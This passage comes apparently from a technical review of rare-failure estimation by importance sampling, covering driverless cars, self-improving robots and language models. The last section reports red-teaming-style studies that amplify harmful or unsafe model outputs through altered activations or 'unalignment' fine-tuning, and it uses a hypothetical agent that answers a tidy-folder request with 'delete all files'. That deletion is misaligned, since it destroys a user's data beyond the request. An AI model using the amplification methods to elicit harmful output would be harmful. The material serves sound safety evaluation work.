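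### Savings for two simulated cars

The team tested a rule-based car and a car controlled by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. They counted the tests needed to get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimate. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| | Rule-based car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
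| Tests with plain sampling | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests with altered traffic, main result | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500-fold | about 6,000-fold |
| Tests with altered traffic, ten-run averages for three values of ε | 114,000 to 185,000 | 2,270 to 9,400 |

Based on the ten-run averages, the reduction is about 240- to 390-fold for the rule-based car and 15,000- to 62,000-fold for the learned one. Part of this spread may come from the stopping rule, which uses the measured error and therefore stops the count too early if no crash with a large weight has occurred. The lowest counts are thus not necessarily the best results.

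According to the supplement by Feng and colleagues, the rule-based car used the same kind of driving model as the surrogate but followed more closely, aiming for a gap of 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5. The learned car had a completely different design, yet the method saved more tests on it. Its lower crash rate explains only about a threefold difference in savings. Evidently, a surrogate can work well without resembling the tested car, as long as it predicts which manoeuvres endanger that car.

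Altered traffic caused the learned car to crash in 4.6% of tests. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types matched those from plain sampling to within the chosen precision. Plain sampling was feasible in this simulator, taking about 19 hours for the rule-based car and 65 hours for the learned one on 500 processor cores. The method cut this to minutes or seconds, but the speedup would matter more for slower simulators and real cars.

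### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method uses a fixed ε and a fixed formula for the proposal. Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced both with a neural network in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). At each critical moment, the network sets the probability that the selected vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in the same proportions as in natural driving.

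The network learns to minimise the variance of the estimate. Let I be 1 if a test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Let W be the test's weight under the network's proposal, and W_b its weight under the proposal that collected the training data. The variance depends on the average of I·W² under the network's proposal, which equals the average of I·W·W_b over the training data. The reward for each test is therefore −I·W·W_b, which penalises crashes with large weights the most.

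Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because crashes are rare and most steps don't affect them, so updates based on all the steps are mostly noise. Dense reinforcement learning removes every step at which no available manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash, then joins the remaining steps. If the removed steps make no difference, the average update stays the same and the variance of the updates falls.

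Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled eight vehicles to make the tested car crash as often as possible. The method removed 99.3% of steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5% of episodes. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

When the network collected its own training data, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. The reward penalises only crashes, so a network can improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected data with a fixed proposal that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, which kept such crashes in the data.

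The network still depends on a surrogate-based measure to pick the critical moments, the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre, so it has no influence at moments the measure rates as harmless.

### From the simulator to the test track

The table shows the number of tests needed to reach the same 30% precision as before.

| Test | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
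| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400-fold |
| Highway test track, 4 km | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000-fold |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane highway, the weighted estimate agreed with a reference crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million tests. The reference rate came from 234 million plain tests, which produced only about 37 crashes, so its standard error is about 16%. The comparison rules out a large bias in the weighted estimate, but not one of 10% or 20%.

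The reduction in driving distance is smaller when each test is longer. On the three-lane highway, the car had to cover about 18,000 km in total when each test was 400 metres long, but 45,000 km when each was 25 km. Plain sampling needed about 40 million km in both cases. Longer tests contain more critical moments and therefore more weights to multiply, which probably explains the difference.

For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. As the car drove, a simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio, so all crashes were with virtual vehicles. The experiment tested how the car planned and carried out its manoeuvres, but not whether its sensors could detect other traffic.

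The reductions on the tracks are much larger because the problem was easier. The team estimated that tests with the data-based traffic model would take around 10,000 loops, so they used simplified traffic models instead. Plain sampling would have required 25 million highway loops, or 100 million km. Nobody drove them, so there is no physical reference rate for checking the estimate. The stated precision comes from the measured error over 156 tests, at least 25 of which must have ended in a virtual crash to reach it.

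The reductions above count only tests, although Michigan Engineering (2023) describes the method as making testing "much cheaper". These counts exclude the work of building digital copies of the tracks, collecting the traffic data, and training the network, which used a cluster with 500 processor cores. A tester can reuse this work for several cars. For a second simulated car, the trained environment needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than plain sampling, without retraining.

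The traffic data also limits the accuracy of the estimates. The 2021 study used about 186 million data points recorded ten times a second, which is at most about 5,200 hours of highway driving in dry daylight. Even at the top recorded speed, a car would cover less distance in that time than the rule-based car covers between crashes. The natural probabilities of the rarest manoeuvres are therefore uncertain, and this error also affects plain sampling in the same simulator.

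### When the tested car fails differently

Like the weaker agents in DeepMind's method, the surrogate is used to find situations where failures are likely, so its overall failure rate doesn't have to match the tested car's. Weaker agents usually share the tested agent's design and training, but a surrogate may have little in common with the tested car.

Both can miss failures. In the cut-in example, suppose the tested car handles cut-ins well but sometimes swerves into a neighbour that holds its speed. The surrogate predicted no danger from a neighbour holding its speed, so the test traffic includes this behaviour only half as often as natural traffic does. Each such crash therefore has a weight of 2, which doubles at every further critical moment where the surrogate is wrong in this way. Most estimates would be too low, as with the humanoid's missed region.

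One remedy is to correct the surrogate as test results arrive. Yang and colleagues did this by retraining or recombining surrogates, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. Early in testing, however, a car that seldom crashes produces few results that are informative enough to guide the adaptation.

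A second remedy is to use the surrogate as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps cancel out noise. The tester runs the surrogate in the same situations as the car and estimates

p = average of w · (I − c·S) + c · p_S

Here I is 1 if the car crashes, S is 1 if the surrogate crashes, and w is the importance weight. p_S is the surrogate's crash rate, which takes little computation to measure precisely in simulation, and c is a constant fixed in advance. If the car and the surrogate usually crash in the same situations, most of the noise cancels. With the best c, a correlation of 0.9 between their weighted outcomes cuts the variance about fivefold, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only a quarter. A poor surrogate therefore reduces the variance only slightly, although it doesn't bias the average. It also doesn't reveal crashes in situations the tester never draws.

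*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on the surrogate. It trains the surrogate on the test results, uses it to predict the outcomes of untested scenarios on a fine grid, and reports the share predicted to be hazardous. This uses every test result, but any error in the surrogate affects the final figure because there are no weighted tests to correct it. The share is also not a crash rate, because it counts all scenarios equally even though some are much more common than others.

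### Testing with only 5 to 20 scenarios

Regulators and outside testers may be able to run only a few tests per car. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces random draws with a fixed set of 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins, each defined by the gap between the vehicles and how fast it changes. A neural network weights each cut-in by how many natural situations resemble it, and the weighted share of crashes is the estimated crash rate. The team chooses the set that minimises the largest error across four stand-in driving models.

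The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true crash rate for three simulated cars.

| Method | Crash rate 0.30% | Crash rate 0.14% | Crash rate 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chosen tests | 24% | 42% | 35% |
| 10 chosen tests | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| 20 chosen tests | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| 20 tests spread evenly | 59% | 62% | 76% |

These are small errors for so few tests, since 20 natural cut-ins would almost never include a crash. Li and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the error for any car whose crash chances are a weighted average of the surrogates' chances. With 10 tests, the limit is 0.000149, or 32% of the crash rate for the safest of 1,000 such cars.

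For a car outside this group, the error can exceed the limit by an amount the tester cannot calculate. The three cars in the table tested this only mildly, because they used the same type of driving model as the surrogates with different settings. Random sampling would eventually reveal a failure that no surrogate shares, whereas repeating a fixed set of tests gives the same wrong answer every time.

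### Combining cheap and costly simulations at Waymo

Researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company, use a surrogate to choose tests but base the final estimate on real test outcomes. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tested a planner on 44,911 recorded driving situations. A full test of one situation consists of 32 simulated runs, and a cheap test uses five of them. The team set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1% of situations counted as failures. The method has three steps:

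1. Run cheap and full tests on selected situations, with a total cost equal to 50 full tests. After each batch, a Gaussian process predicts the time to collision in every situation, and the method selects the tests that should reduce uncertainty about the failure rate most for their cost.
2. Score each situation by its predicted chance of failure, raised to the power 2.5.
3. Draw about 2,250 situations in proportion to these scores, run full tests on them and weight the results.

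The third step keeps the estimate right on average even if the Gaussian process is wrong. The tester can calculate the weights exactly, because the list of situations is finite and scoring all of them takes little computation. The method found 51% of all failures, compared with about 5% for random testing.

Sinha and colleagues report about 15 times less variance than with plain sampling, but their plain-sampling baseline drew situations according to random scores, which adds noise. By the standard formula, ordinary plain sampling with 2,250 draws has a relative variance of 0.044, compared with 0.0085 for their method, so the actual reduction is about fivefold. The low-compute simulations mainly helped find failures. Without them, the method found 39% of failures, but the variance was about the same.

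Another baseline, similar to DeepMind's use of weaker agents, scored situations with a difficulty model trained on simulations of various planner versions. It found 5.1% of failures, hardly more than random testing, and its relative variance was 0.054, slightly worse than the 0.044 expected from plain sampling. Results from other versions were therefore of little use for this planner, although the model predicted general difficulty without accounting for which version was being tested.

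### Can corrected estimates replace road miles?

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ways to reduce the road testing needed to show that a driving system's remaining risk is acceptable, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They start from a formula in the safety standard ISO 21448, which matches the plain-sampling rule for zero failures. If the highest acceptable rate of dangerous events is A per mile, a car must drive about 3/A miles without a dangerous event to pass at 95% confidence.

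Importance sampling could in principle reduce this distance by sending test cars along riskier routes and weighting the results. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of this in road testing and call the idea hypothetical. A route involves many features of the road, weather and traffic, and routes that are risky for one system may not be risky for another. Finding those routes also takes road data, which reduces the saving.

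They also warn against reducing the required distance merely because some routes are correlated with failures. The objection is sound when testers count risky miles as worth more without calculating weights. It is weaker against importance sampling, whose estimates are right on average whether or not the route causes the failures. However, the tester must know how often the system would use each route in normal service, and conditions on that route during the tests must match those in service.

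Scenario-based tests are unlikely to include every influence on a real road, and simulators reproduce sensors and surroundings imperfectly. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no alternative can fully replace road testing. They expect some road testing to remain necessary even if scenario-based methods mature, because testers use road data to check that their scenarios cover real driving.

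## One risk model for training and testing robots, 2026

The road-testing methods measure a car's failure rate but do not improve the car. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use predicted risk to improve robots as well as to test them, in *Self-Evolving Learning for Embodied AI with Criticality Model* (also titled *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*). One of them, Shuo Feng, was first author of the vehicle studies. Vehicle research has moved in the same direction. The University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars near-miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026) reports that adding near misses to the training data improved safety by up to 90%.

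The team uses a single risk model, which it calls a criticality model, to select scenarios for further training, to choose at run time which of two versions of the agent should act, and to supply the proposal distribution for evaluation. This avoids building a separate predictor for testing, but a mistake in the model affects all three uses.

### The training loop

The procedure runs as follows:

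1. Run the current agent under random disturbances or from varied initial conditions, and record which rollouts fail.
2. Train a small neural network, the risk model, on these outcomes.
3. Use its scores to collect more scenarios in which failure looks likely. For agents that learn by imitation, use them to select demonstrations.
4. Train a new version of the agent, the specialist, on the result.
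5. Repeat with the new version until the failure rate stops falling.
6. At run time, let the specialist act when the risk score reaches a threshold, and the original agent otherwise.

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the team draws training examples in proportion to their importance weights, which restores the natural frequencies. The benefit should then come from seeing a greater variety of failures. In a toy classification task, He and colleagues compared a varied training set, with ten unusual scenarios seen once each, to a repetitive one, with one unusual scenario seen ten times. On the nine unusual scenarios missing from the repetitive set, accuracy was 77% with the varied set and 45% with the repetitive set. On ordinary examples, accuracy was 71% with the varied set and 92% with the repetitive set, because the varied set contained one ordinary scenario instead of ten.

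### The proposal and the estimator

The natural distribution is uniform over a list of M candidates, such as bumps in the ground or positions of an object. The proposal is a defensive mixture:

Q(x) = (1−ε) · κ(x)/(sum of κ over all candidates) + ε/M

Here κ(x) is the risk score or an exponential function of it, and ε is the uniform share. After N tests, the estimated failure probability is

(W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … + W_N I_N)/N

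where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and W is the importance weight of the whole rollout. The team divides by N and not by the sum of the weights, which avoids bias.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1, κ is the score itself, and the average score is 0.2. The tester draws a candidate with a score of 0.8 at 3.7 times its natural rate, so it has a weight of 0.27. A candidate with a score of 0.01 has a weight of 6.9.

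Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), also at Tsinghua University, define criticality as the probability of a failure within a given time and aim to predict it precisely. The scores in the 2026 robot study are useful for ranking situations but are not calibrated probabilities. For the Go2, a four-legged walking robot, the 2026 team kept only one in 100 safe steps as training data, which inflates the scores much as reweighting the training examples did for Indago. A true chance of 0.1% becomes a score of about 9%, and a true chance of 10% becomes 92%, so the order is preserved but the ratio between the two falls from 100 to about 10.

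The physical arm's risk model was trained on 99 labelled episodes. Its reported accuracy and F1 score imply that at least 32 of them were failures, although the original agent's estimated failure rate is 11%. A model trained on such data will tend to overstate the risk when failures occur at their natural rate. As with DeepMind's predictor, this makes the evaluation noisier but does not bias it.

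### Go2: 120,000 weighted rollouts

In simulation, the Go2 robot must reach a destination within 40 steps. At each step the tester places a bump or hollow on the ground, chosen from 10,000 combinations of distance, sideways offset, radius and height. The robot fails if it falls, hits something hard or gets stuck. The weighted estimate of the failure rate was 0.000358 for the original agent and 0.000147 for the final system, a reduction of 59%.

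With 120,000 plain rollouts, a tester would expect about 43 failures from the original agent and 18 from the final system. The relative standard errors of the estimated failure rates would be about 15% and 24%.

In a paired comparison over 120,000 weighted test episodes, the final system succeeded in 681 where the original agent had failed, and failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The original therefore failed at least 681 times, which is at least 16 times as often as under plain sampling. If all these failures had equal weights, the estimate would be as precise as one from at least 16 times as many plain rollouts. The actual gain in precision could be much smaller, because each weight is a product over as many as 40 steps and the weights may therefore be very unequal.

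Differences in weight also account for part of the reported 59% improvement, since the unweighted number of failures fell by at most 51%.

### A physical arm: 50 weighted trials

The physical task is to pick up a banana and place it on a plate. The team generated 10,000 random layouts and scored each using eight coordinates taken from a camera image. Over 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original agent, 6.05% for the specialist alone and 3.72% for the two combined. With plain sampling, 50 trials would have produced five or six failures from the original agent and about two from the combined system, too few to show a clear difference.

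The weighted trials are not very precise either, with an effective sample size of only 12.44. He and colleagues also trained an agent on randomly collected data and combined it with the original using the same risk model. This system failed 8.53% of the time, 4.81 percentage points more than the one trained on risk-selected data. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.00 to 9.90 points, so the benefit of selecting training data by risk is uncertain.

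The count of 50 trials also excludes the 99 episodes used to train the risk model. A tester who used all 149 runs for plain sampling would expect about 17 failures from the original agent, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points in the estimated failure rate. Not all of the 99 episodes should count toward testing, since the risk model was also used for training and routing. He and colleagues do not claim that the method reduces the total amount of data or computing needed.

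### What the intervals leave out

The team calculated the arm's intervals by resampling the completed trials many times. This shows how much the result depends on which trials happened to occur, but it cannot add a kind of failure that none of them contained, so error in the risk model can make an interval too narrow. The risk model is also part of the system under test, because it determines which version of the agent acts. Retraining it on other episodes could produce a system with a different failure rate, and the intervals leave out this variation too.

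The threshold also matters. On the Go2, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 reduced the estimated failure rate from 0.000243 to 0.000147, which accounts for almost half of the total improvement. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the best thresholds for four groups of tasks ranged from 0 to 0.9. The team chose thresholds on separate validation data, which limits the bias from picking the best result. However, the intervals don't account for the choice of threshold, differences between training runs, or the choice of which training round to report.

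Another omission is the difference between the list of candidates and the real world. For the arm, the size of the list adds little error, because with 10,000 random layouts the failure rate on the list should be within about 0.3 points (one standard error) of the rate for the generator that produced them. The larger uncertainty is whether people would place bananas and plates as the generator does. The Go2 estimate likewise assumes that every combination of bump properties is equally common, which is unlikely on any real terrain.

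Dietrich and colleagues' certified upper bound allows for failures not yet seen, but it would be useless for the arm because, with 50 trials and a weight cap of 10, the bound's last term alone is 176%.

### A blind spot shared by training and testing

Suppose the arm often drops the banana in one kind of layout that the risk model ranks as safe. The training set will contain few such layouts, the original agent, not the specialist, will handle them at run time, and the evaluation will seldom include them. The arm can therefore keep dropping the banana in these layouts through every round of training while the estimated failure rate falls.

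The arm was tested on few such layouts. Only eight of its 50 trials had scores too low for the specialist to act. As a rough reconstruction, suppose that these eight trials had one weight, the other 42 had another, and the average weight was 1. An effective sample size of 12.44 then implies weights of about 5 and 0.24, so the eight trials represent about 80% of natural layouts. A single failure among them would have added 10 points to the estimate. Since the combined system's estimate was only 3.72%, all eight must have succeeded. Eight successes in eight trials are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31% on these layouts.

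Training can also make the agent worse where the risk model predicts little danger. He and colleagues report that specialists tend to lose some ability in ordinary situations, as expected from the toy experiment. Routing limits the damage by leaving those situations to the original agent, but only if the risk model ranks situations correctly. An evaluation guided by the same ranking is poorly suited to checking whether it is correct.

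Some failures may be hard for the risk model to learn. For the Go2, the team labelled only the last four steps before a failure as dangerous. If a bump unbalanced the robot ten steps before it fell, that bump would count as safe in the training data.

Two features of the method reduce the problem. The uniform share keeps the estimate right on average, but it is only 10% when collecting data for the arm and 1% in the simulated ManiSkill manipulation tasks. In ManiSkill, the method also switches to fully uniform sampling when no candidate scores above 0.5, which gives more protection when nothing looks dangerous.

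The team also retrains the risk model as the agent changes, so that it can learn about new failures. But for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the new data come mostly from situations that the previous model ranked as dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that recall could fall sharply when a surrogate was trained on tests it had selected. He and colleagues did not compare retraining with keeping the first risk model, so the benefit of retraining is unknown.

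On three simulated benchmarks, the team counted failures without using the risk model to choose the tests. These counts are the best evidence against a serious blind spot in the model.

| Task | Evaluation | Original agent | Specialist alone | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill (stacking cubes, inserting pegs) | 50,000 plain rollouts | 5.84% | 2.88% | 2.88% |
| LIBERO (40 arm tasks) | 6,000 plain rollouts | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
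| RoboTwin (50 two-armed tasks) | 1,000 plain rollouts | 14.40% | 16.30% | 13.30% |

The strongest evidence comes from ManiSkill, where failures fell from about 2,900 to 1,400. The specialist handled every situation there, so the result does not depend on routing. The improvements on the other two benchmarks were smaller. On LIBERO, the final system's failure rate was 0.47 percentage points lower than the original agent's, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.82. On RoboTwin, the final system fixed 19 failures and introduced eight, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

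Direct counting also showed that the specialist alone failed more often than the original agent on LIBERO and RoboTwin. On the physical arm, it appeared to cut failures by almost half. The specialist's effect may really differ between the tasks, but the 50 trials on the arm were concentrated on high-risk layouts and could easily have missed new failures on easy ones.

Using a different predictor for testing would make it less likely that training and evaluation miss the same failures. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) study how to select test examples for a model when checking each answer is expensive. They advise against using the model itself to select them, because the predictions used for selection would then always match the ones being tested. The alternatives they prefer include models of a different type, whose errors are less closely related to those of the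 model under test. The robots' risk model is separate from the agent, so the agent does not select its own tests, but the same risk scores determine both what the agent learns and how it is tested.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that selecting tests with an uninformative surrogate worked about as well as uniform sampling, so a poor predictor does not always do much harm. This is less reassuring for rare failures, where a confidently wrong predictor is more dangerous than an uninformative one.

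Training can make an evaluation more accurate if it is designed to do so. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast an agent's worst failures by extrapolating from the highest risk scores in a small test set, then train the agent to reduce the forecast's error. In a simulated grid with rare traps, this cut the squared error 14-fold, about as much as training for higher reward did. The forecast can still be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of situation. To address this during training, they compare forecasts from small samples with outcomes in much larger ones, which are more likely to include such situations. The robot method has no comparable penalty for errors in the estimated failure rate.

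For the Go2, 120,000 plain rollouts of each version would probably have been enough to confirm the improvement without relying on the risk model. The expected failure counts were 43 and 18, a difference of more than three standard errors.

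## Rare failures of language models, sampled from altered copies

A language model can answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and harmfully on the next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The randomness therefore comes from the agent's own output rather than from its starting situation or outside disturbances. Several studies from 2026 fix the prompt and estimate how often this random sampling produces a failure.

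Most of them use a copy of the model, altered to fail more often, as the proposal distribution. The copy has the same role as DeepMind's weaker agent, but the tester samples from it directly instead of training a failure predictor on its mistakes. Both models give a known probability to every token, so the tester can calculate the importance weights exactly.

### Weighting an answer token by token

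Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent responds with the three-token command "delete all files".

| Token | Probability, original model | Probability, altered copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| all | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| files | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

The weight of the answer is the product of the three ratios, 0.0125. The altered copy gives this command in 8% of attempts, so the original model gives it in 8% × 0.0125 = 0.1% of attempts.

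Now suppose the original model also has a 1% chance of starting with "erase", and the alteration happens to cut this to 0.1%. The command "erase all files" then accounts for a third of the original model's 0.15% failure rate, but the copy writes it only once in 2,500 attempts. About 82% of evaluations with 500 outputs would miss it and give an estimate about a third too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance per output into two parts:

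(1−r)/r + D/r

Here r is the copy's failure rate, and D is the chi-square distance between the two models' mixes of failures. D is zero if the copy produces each kind of failure in the same proportion as the original. In the example, the first part is about 11 and the second about 271. The total of 282 is less than half the 666 for plain sampling. But a tester who never saw "erase" would measure only about 11 and would believe that the copy had cut the variance almost 90-fold.

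### Altering the activations

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used plain sampling to show that models with safety training still fail occasionally. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and had an automated judge score the answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

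| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the rates with fewer samples, the team altered each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common but also makes the importance weights more uneven. The team chose the strength with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests. The sampling method can also blend the altered copy's token probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model partway through an answer, after which each token's probability ratio is 1.

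Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. They compared their estimates with results from 10,000 plain outputs per request. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many outputs contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. They also excluded requests with no observed failure from the comparison. Some of the reported estimates are far too low to check, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

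### Altering the weights

Angell and colleagues need examples of the unwanted behaviour to build and tune the copy, and these are hard to get when the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's learned weights, using a signal that gives useful feedback even on outputs that don't fail. They penalise changes that move the copy too far from the original.

The signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If it also favours some harmless outputs, the tester wastes samples on them. But if it misses an important kind of failure, the copy will rarely produce that kind, and the penalty cannot correct this.

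The team tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were harmless, such as a given word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens of a story. The team chose them because it could calculate their probabilities precisely. For each ordinary output, it added up the model's probability of choosing the word at every step until the word appeared. The average of this sum is exactly the chance that the word appears, so even outputs without the word contribute to the estimate. The standard error was about 1% for the rarest events. Few real failures allow this shortcut, and a tester who can use it doesn't need importance sampling.

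Yang and colleagues counted the outputs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token stories from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, this took about 1,100 outputs from the altered copy, compared with 92 million under plain sampling. Preparing each copy required another 38,400 outputs, plus computation for training. With this preparation included, the saving was about 950-fold. It was about 1,700-fold for shorter stories, and stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy standard plotted.

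Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard. Plain sampling meets it with about 3/p outputs, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With only 128 outputs after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within an average of 1.17 orders of magnitude of the true probability. With that error, an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million could produce an estimate anywhere from 1 in 1.5 billion to 1 in 7 million.

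For more common events, the training can take more compute than it saves. The next table shows five events, in each of which GPT-2 Small writes three given words in order within ten tokens.

| Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, altered copy | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12-fold | 0.02-fold |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113-fold | 0.4-fold |
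| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

The method breaks even on computing at a failure rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. When the three words could appear in any order, the copy had to cover more kinds of output, and the method cut computing by a factor of only 11 at most.

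Yang and colleagues measure error on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of zero has infinite error. Unlike mean squared error, this measure does not favour estimates near zero. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates appeared to improve most when measured by squared error. The team also ran another group's method, which samples outputs with Markov chains, as NASA's method does. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, although it was given 1.38 times as much computation.

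### Reversing a fine-tune and extrapolating back

When a developer fine-tunes a model to remove a failure, comparing the model before and after shows which changes in token probabilities made the failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse those changes and keep going in the same direction, past the original model, until the failure is common. They tested this on code written by Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model had to write code that compares two secret values without revealing information through how long the comparison takes, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test.

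ALE could simply reweight the failures it finds, but its main estimate comes from a straight line. Let P(α) be the failure rate when the alteration has strength α, and p_α(y) the probability of a particular output y. The failure rate is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs, so by differentiating its logarithm we get

slope of ln P(α) = average slope of ln p_α(y) over failing outputs

The tester can calculate the right-hand side from the token probabilities. One batch of outputs at a single strength α* therefore gives both the failure rate and its slope, s. The estimate for a weaker strength β is

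P(β) ≈ P(α*) · e^(s(β−α*))

The line can underestimate the failure rate when there are several kinds of failure. Suppose that 8% of outputs contain one bug and 4% another, and that the logarithms of their probabilities have slopes of 1.5 and 3. The average slope is 2. Three units down, the line predicts a failure rate of 12% × e^(−6), or 0.03%. If both slopes stay constant, the true rate is about 0.09%, nearly all of it from the first bug. Starting where most outputs fail tends to cause an overestimate, because the failure rate levels off there and the slope is too shallow. ALE tries to avoid this by first measuring how far the altered model has moved from the original at different strengths, which doesn't require anyone to judge the outputs.

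Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Each batch contained 1,024 judged outputs, and the initial scan added more than 1,024 unjudged ones. Across all the short coding tasks, ALE therefore generated 50,200 outputs but judged 14,300. Judging fewer outputs would save more with an expensive judge than it did in these tests, which used an inexpensive program.

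The table shows five of the 12 targets that involved writing whole functions. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count. The second column gives the share of each target's failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures.

| Failure rate by direct count | Failures also found in the altered sample | Estimate from the line | Estimate from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
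| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.02 of the direct count. Missing a failure mode produces this kind of error, an estimate that is far too low, with a narrow interval. Reweighting was accurate when the altered model wrote the same faulty programs as the target. The line did better when the altered model wrote different ones, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this, and in the third row the line was about eight times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure the overlap only because they had direct counts. An ordinary tester wouldn't have these, and so wouldn't know which estimate to trust.

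### Copying promising answers instead of altering the model

A tester can avoid using an altered copy by devoting more of the budget to answers that look likely to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel, pause at checkpoints, and sort the partial answers into groups. They then copy some answers and discard others so that every group has about the same number.

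Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 95 look harmless while five look risky. After resampling, each group contains 50 answers but keeps its original total weight, 0.95 for the harmless group and 0.05 for the risky one. Each harmless answer therefore has a weight of 0.019, and each risky answer has a weight of 0.001. If ten of the risky answers and none of the harmless ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

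The original model writes every token, so there are no token probability ratios to multiply. The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the partial answers, but poor groups make it noisier. Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the model's internal activations and later ones by the judge's score.

The test model has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories, occasionally producing a toxic one. For one prompt, plain sampling of about 1 million outputs gave a rate of 1.24 toxic stories in 100,000. With 14,336 outputs per estimate, the best version of the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using only the judge's score to form groups reduced the method's efficiency to 0.38 times that of plain sampling.

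The altered-activation method of Angell and colleagues also did poorly on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000 over 40 repeats, compared with about 2.9 in 100,000 from the formula for plain sampling. It was therefore about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, whereas on harmful requests it was 10 to 20 times as efficient. This suggests that the gains depend heavily on the task, although Liu and colleagues ran the comparison with their own set-up, and a few large weights can change the standard deviation considerably.

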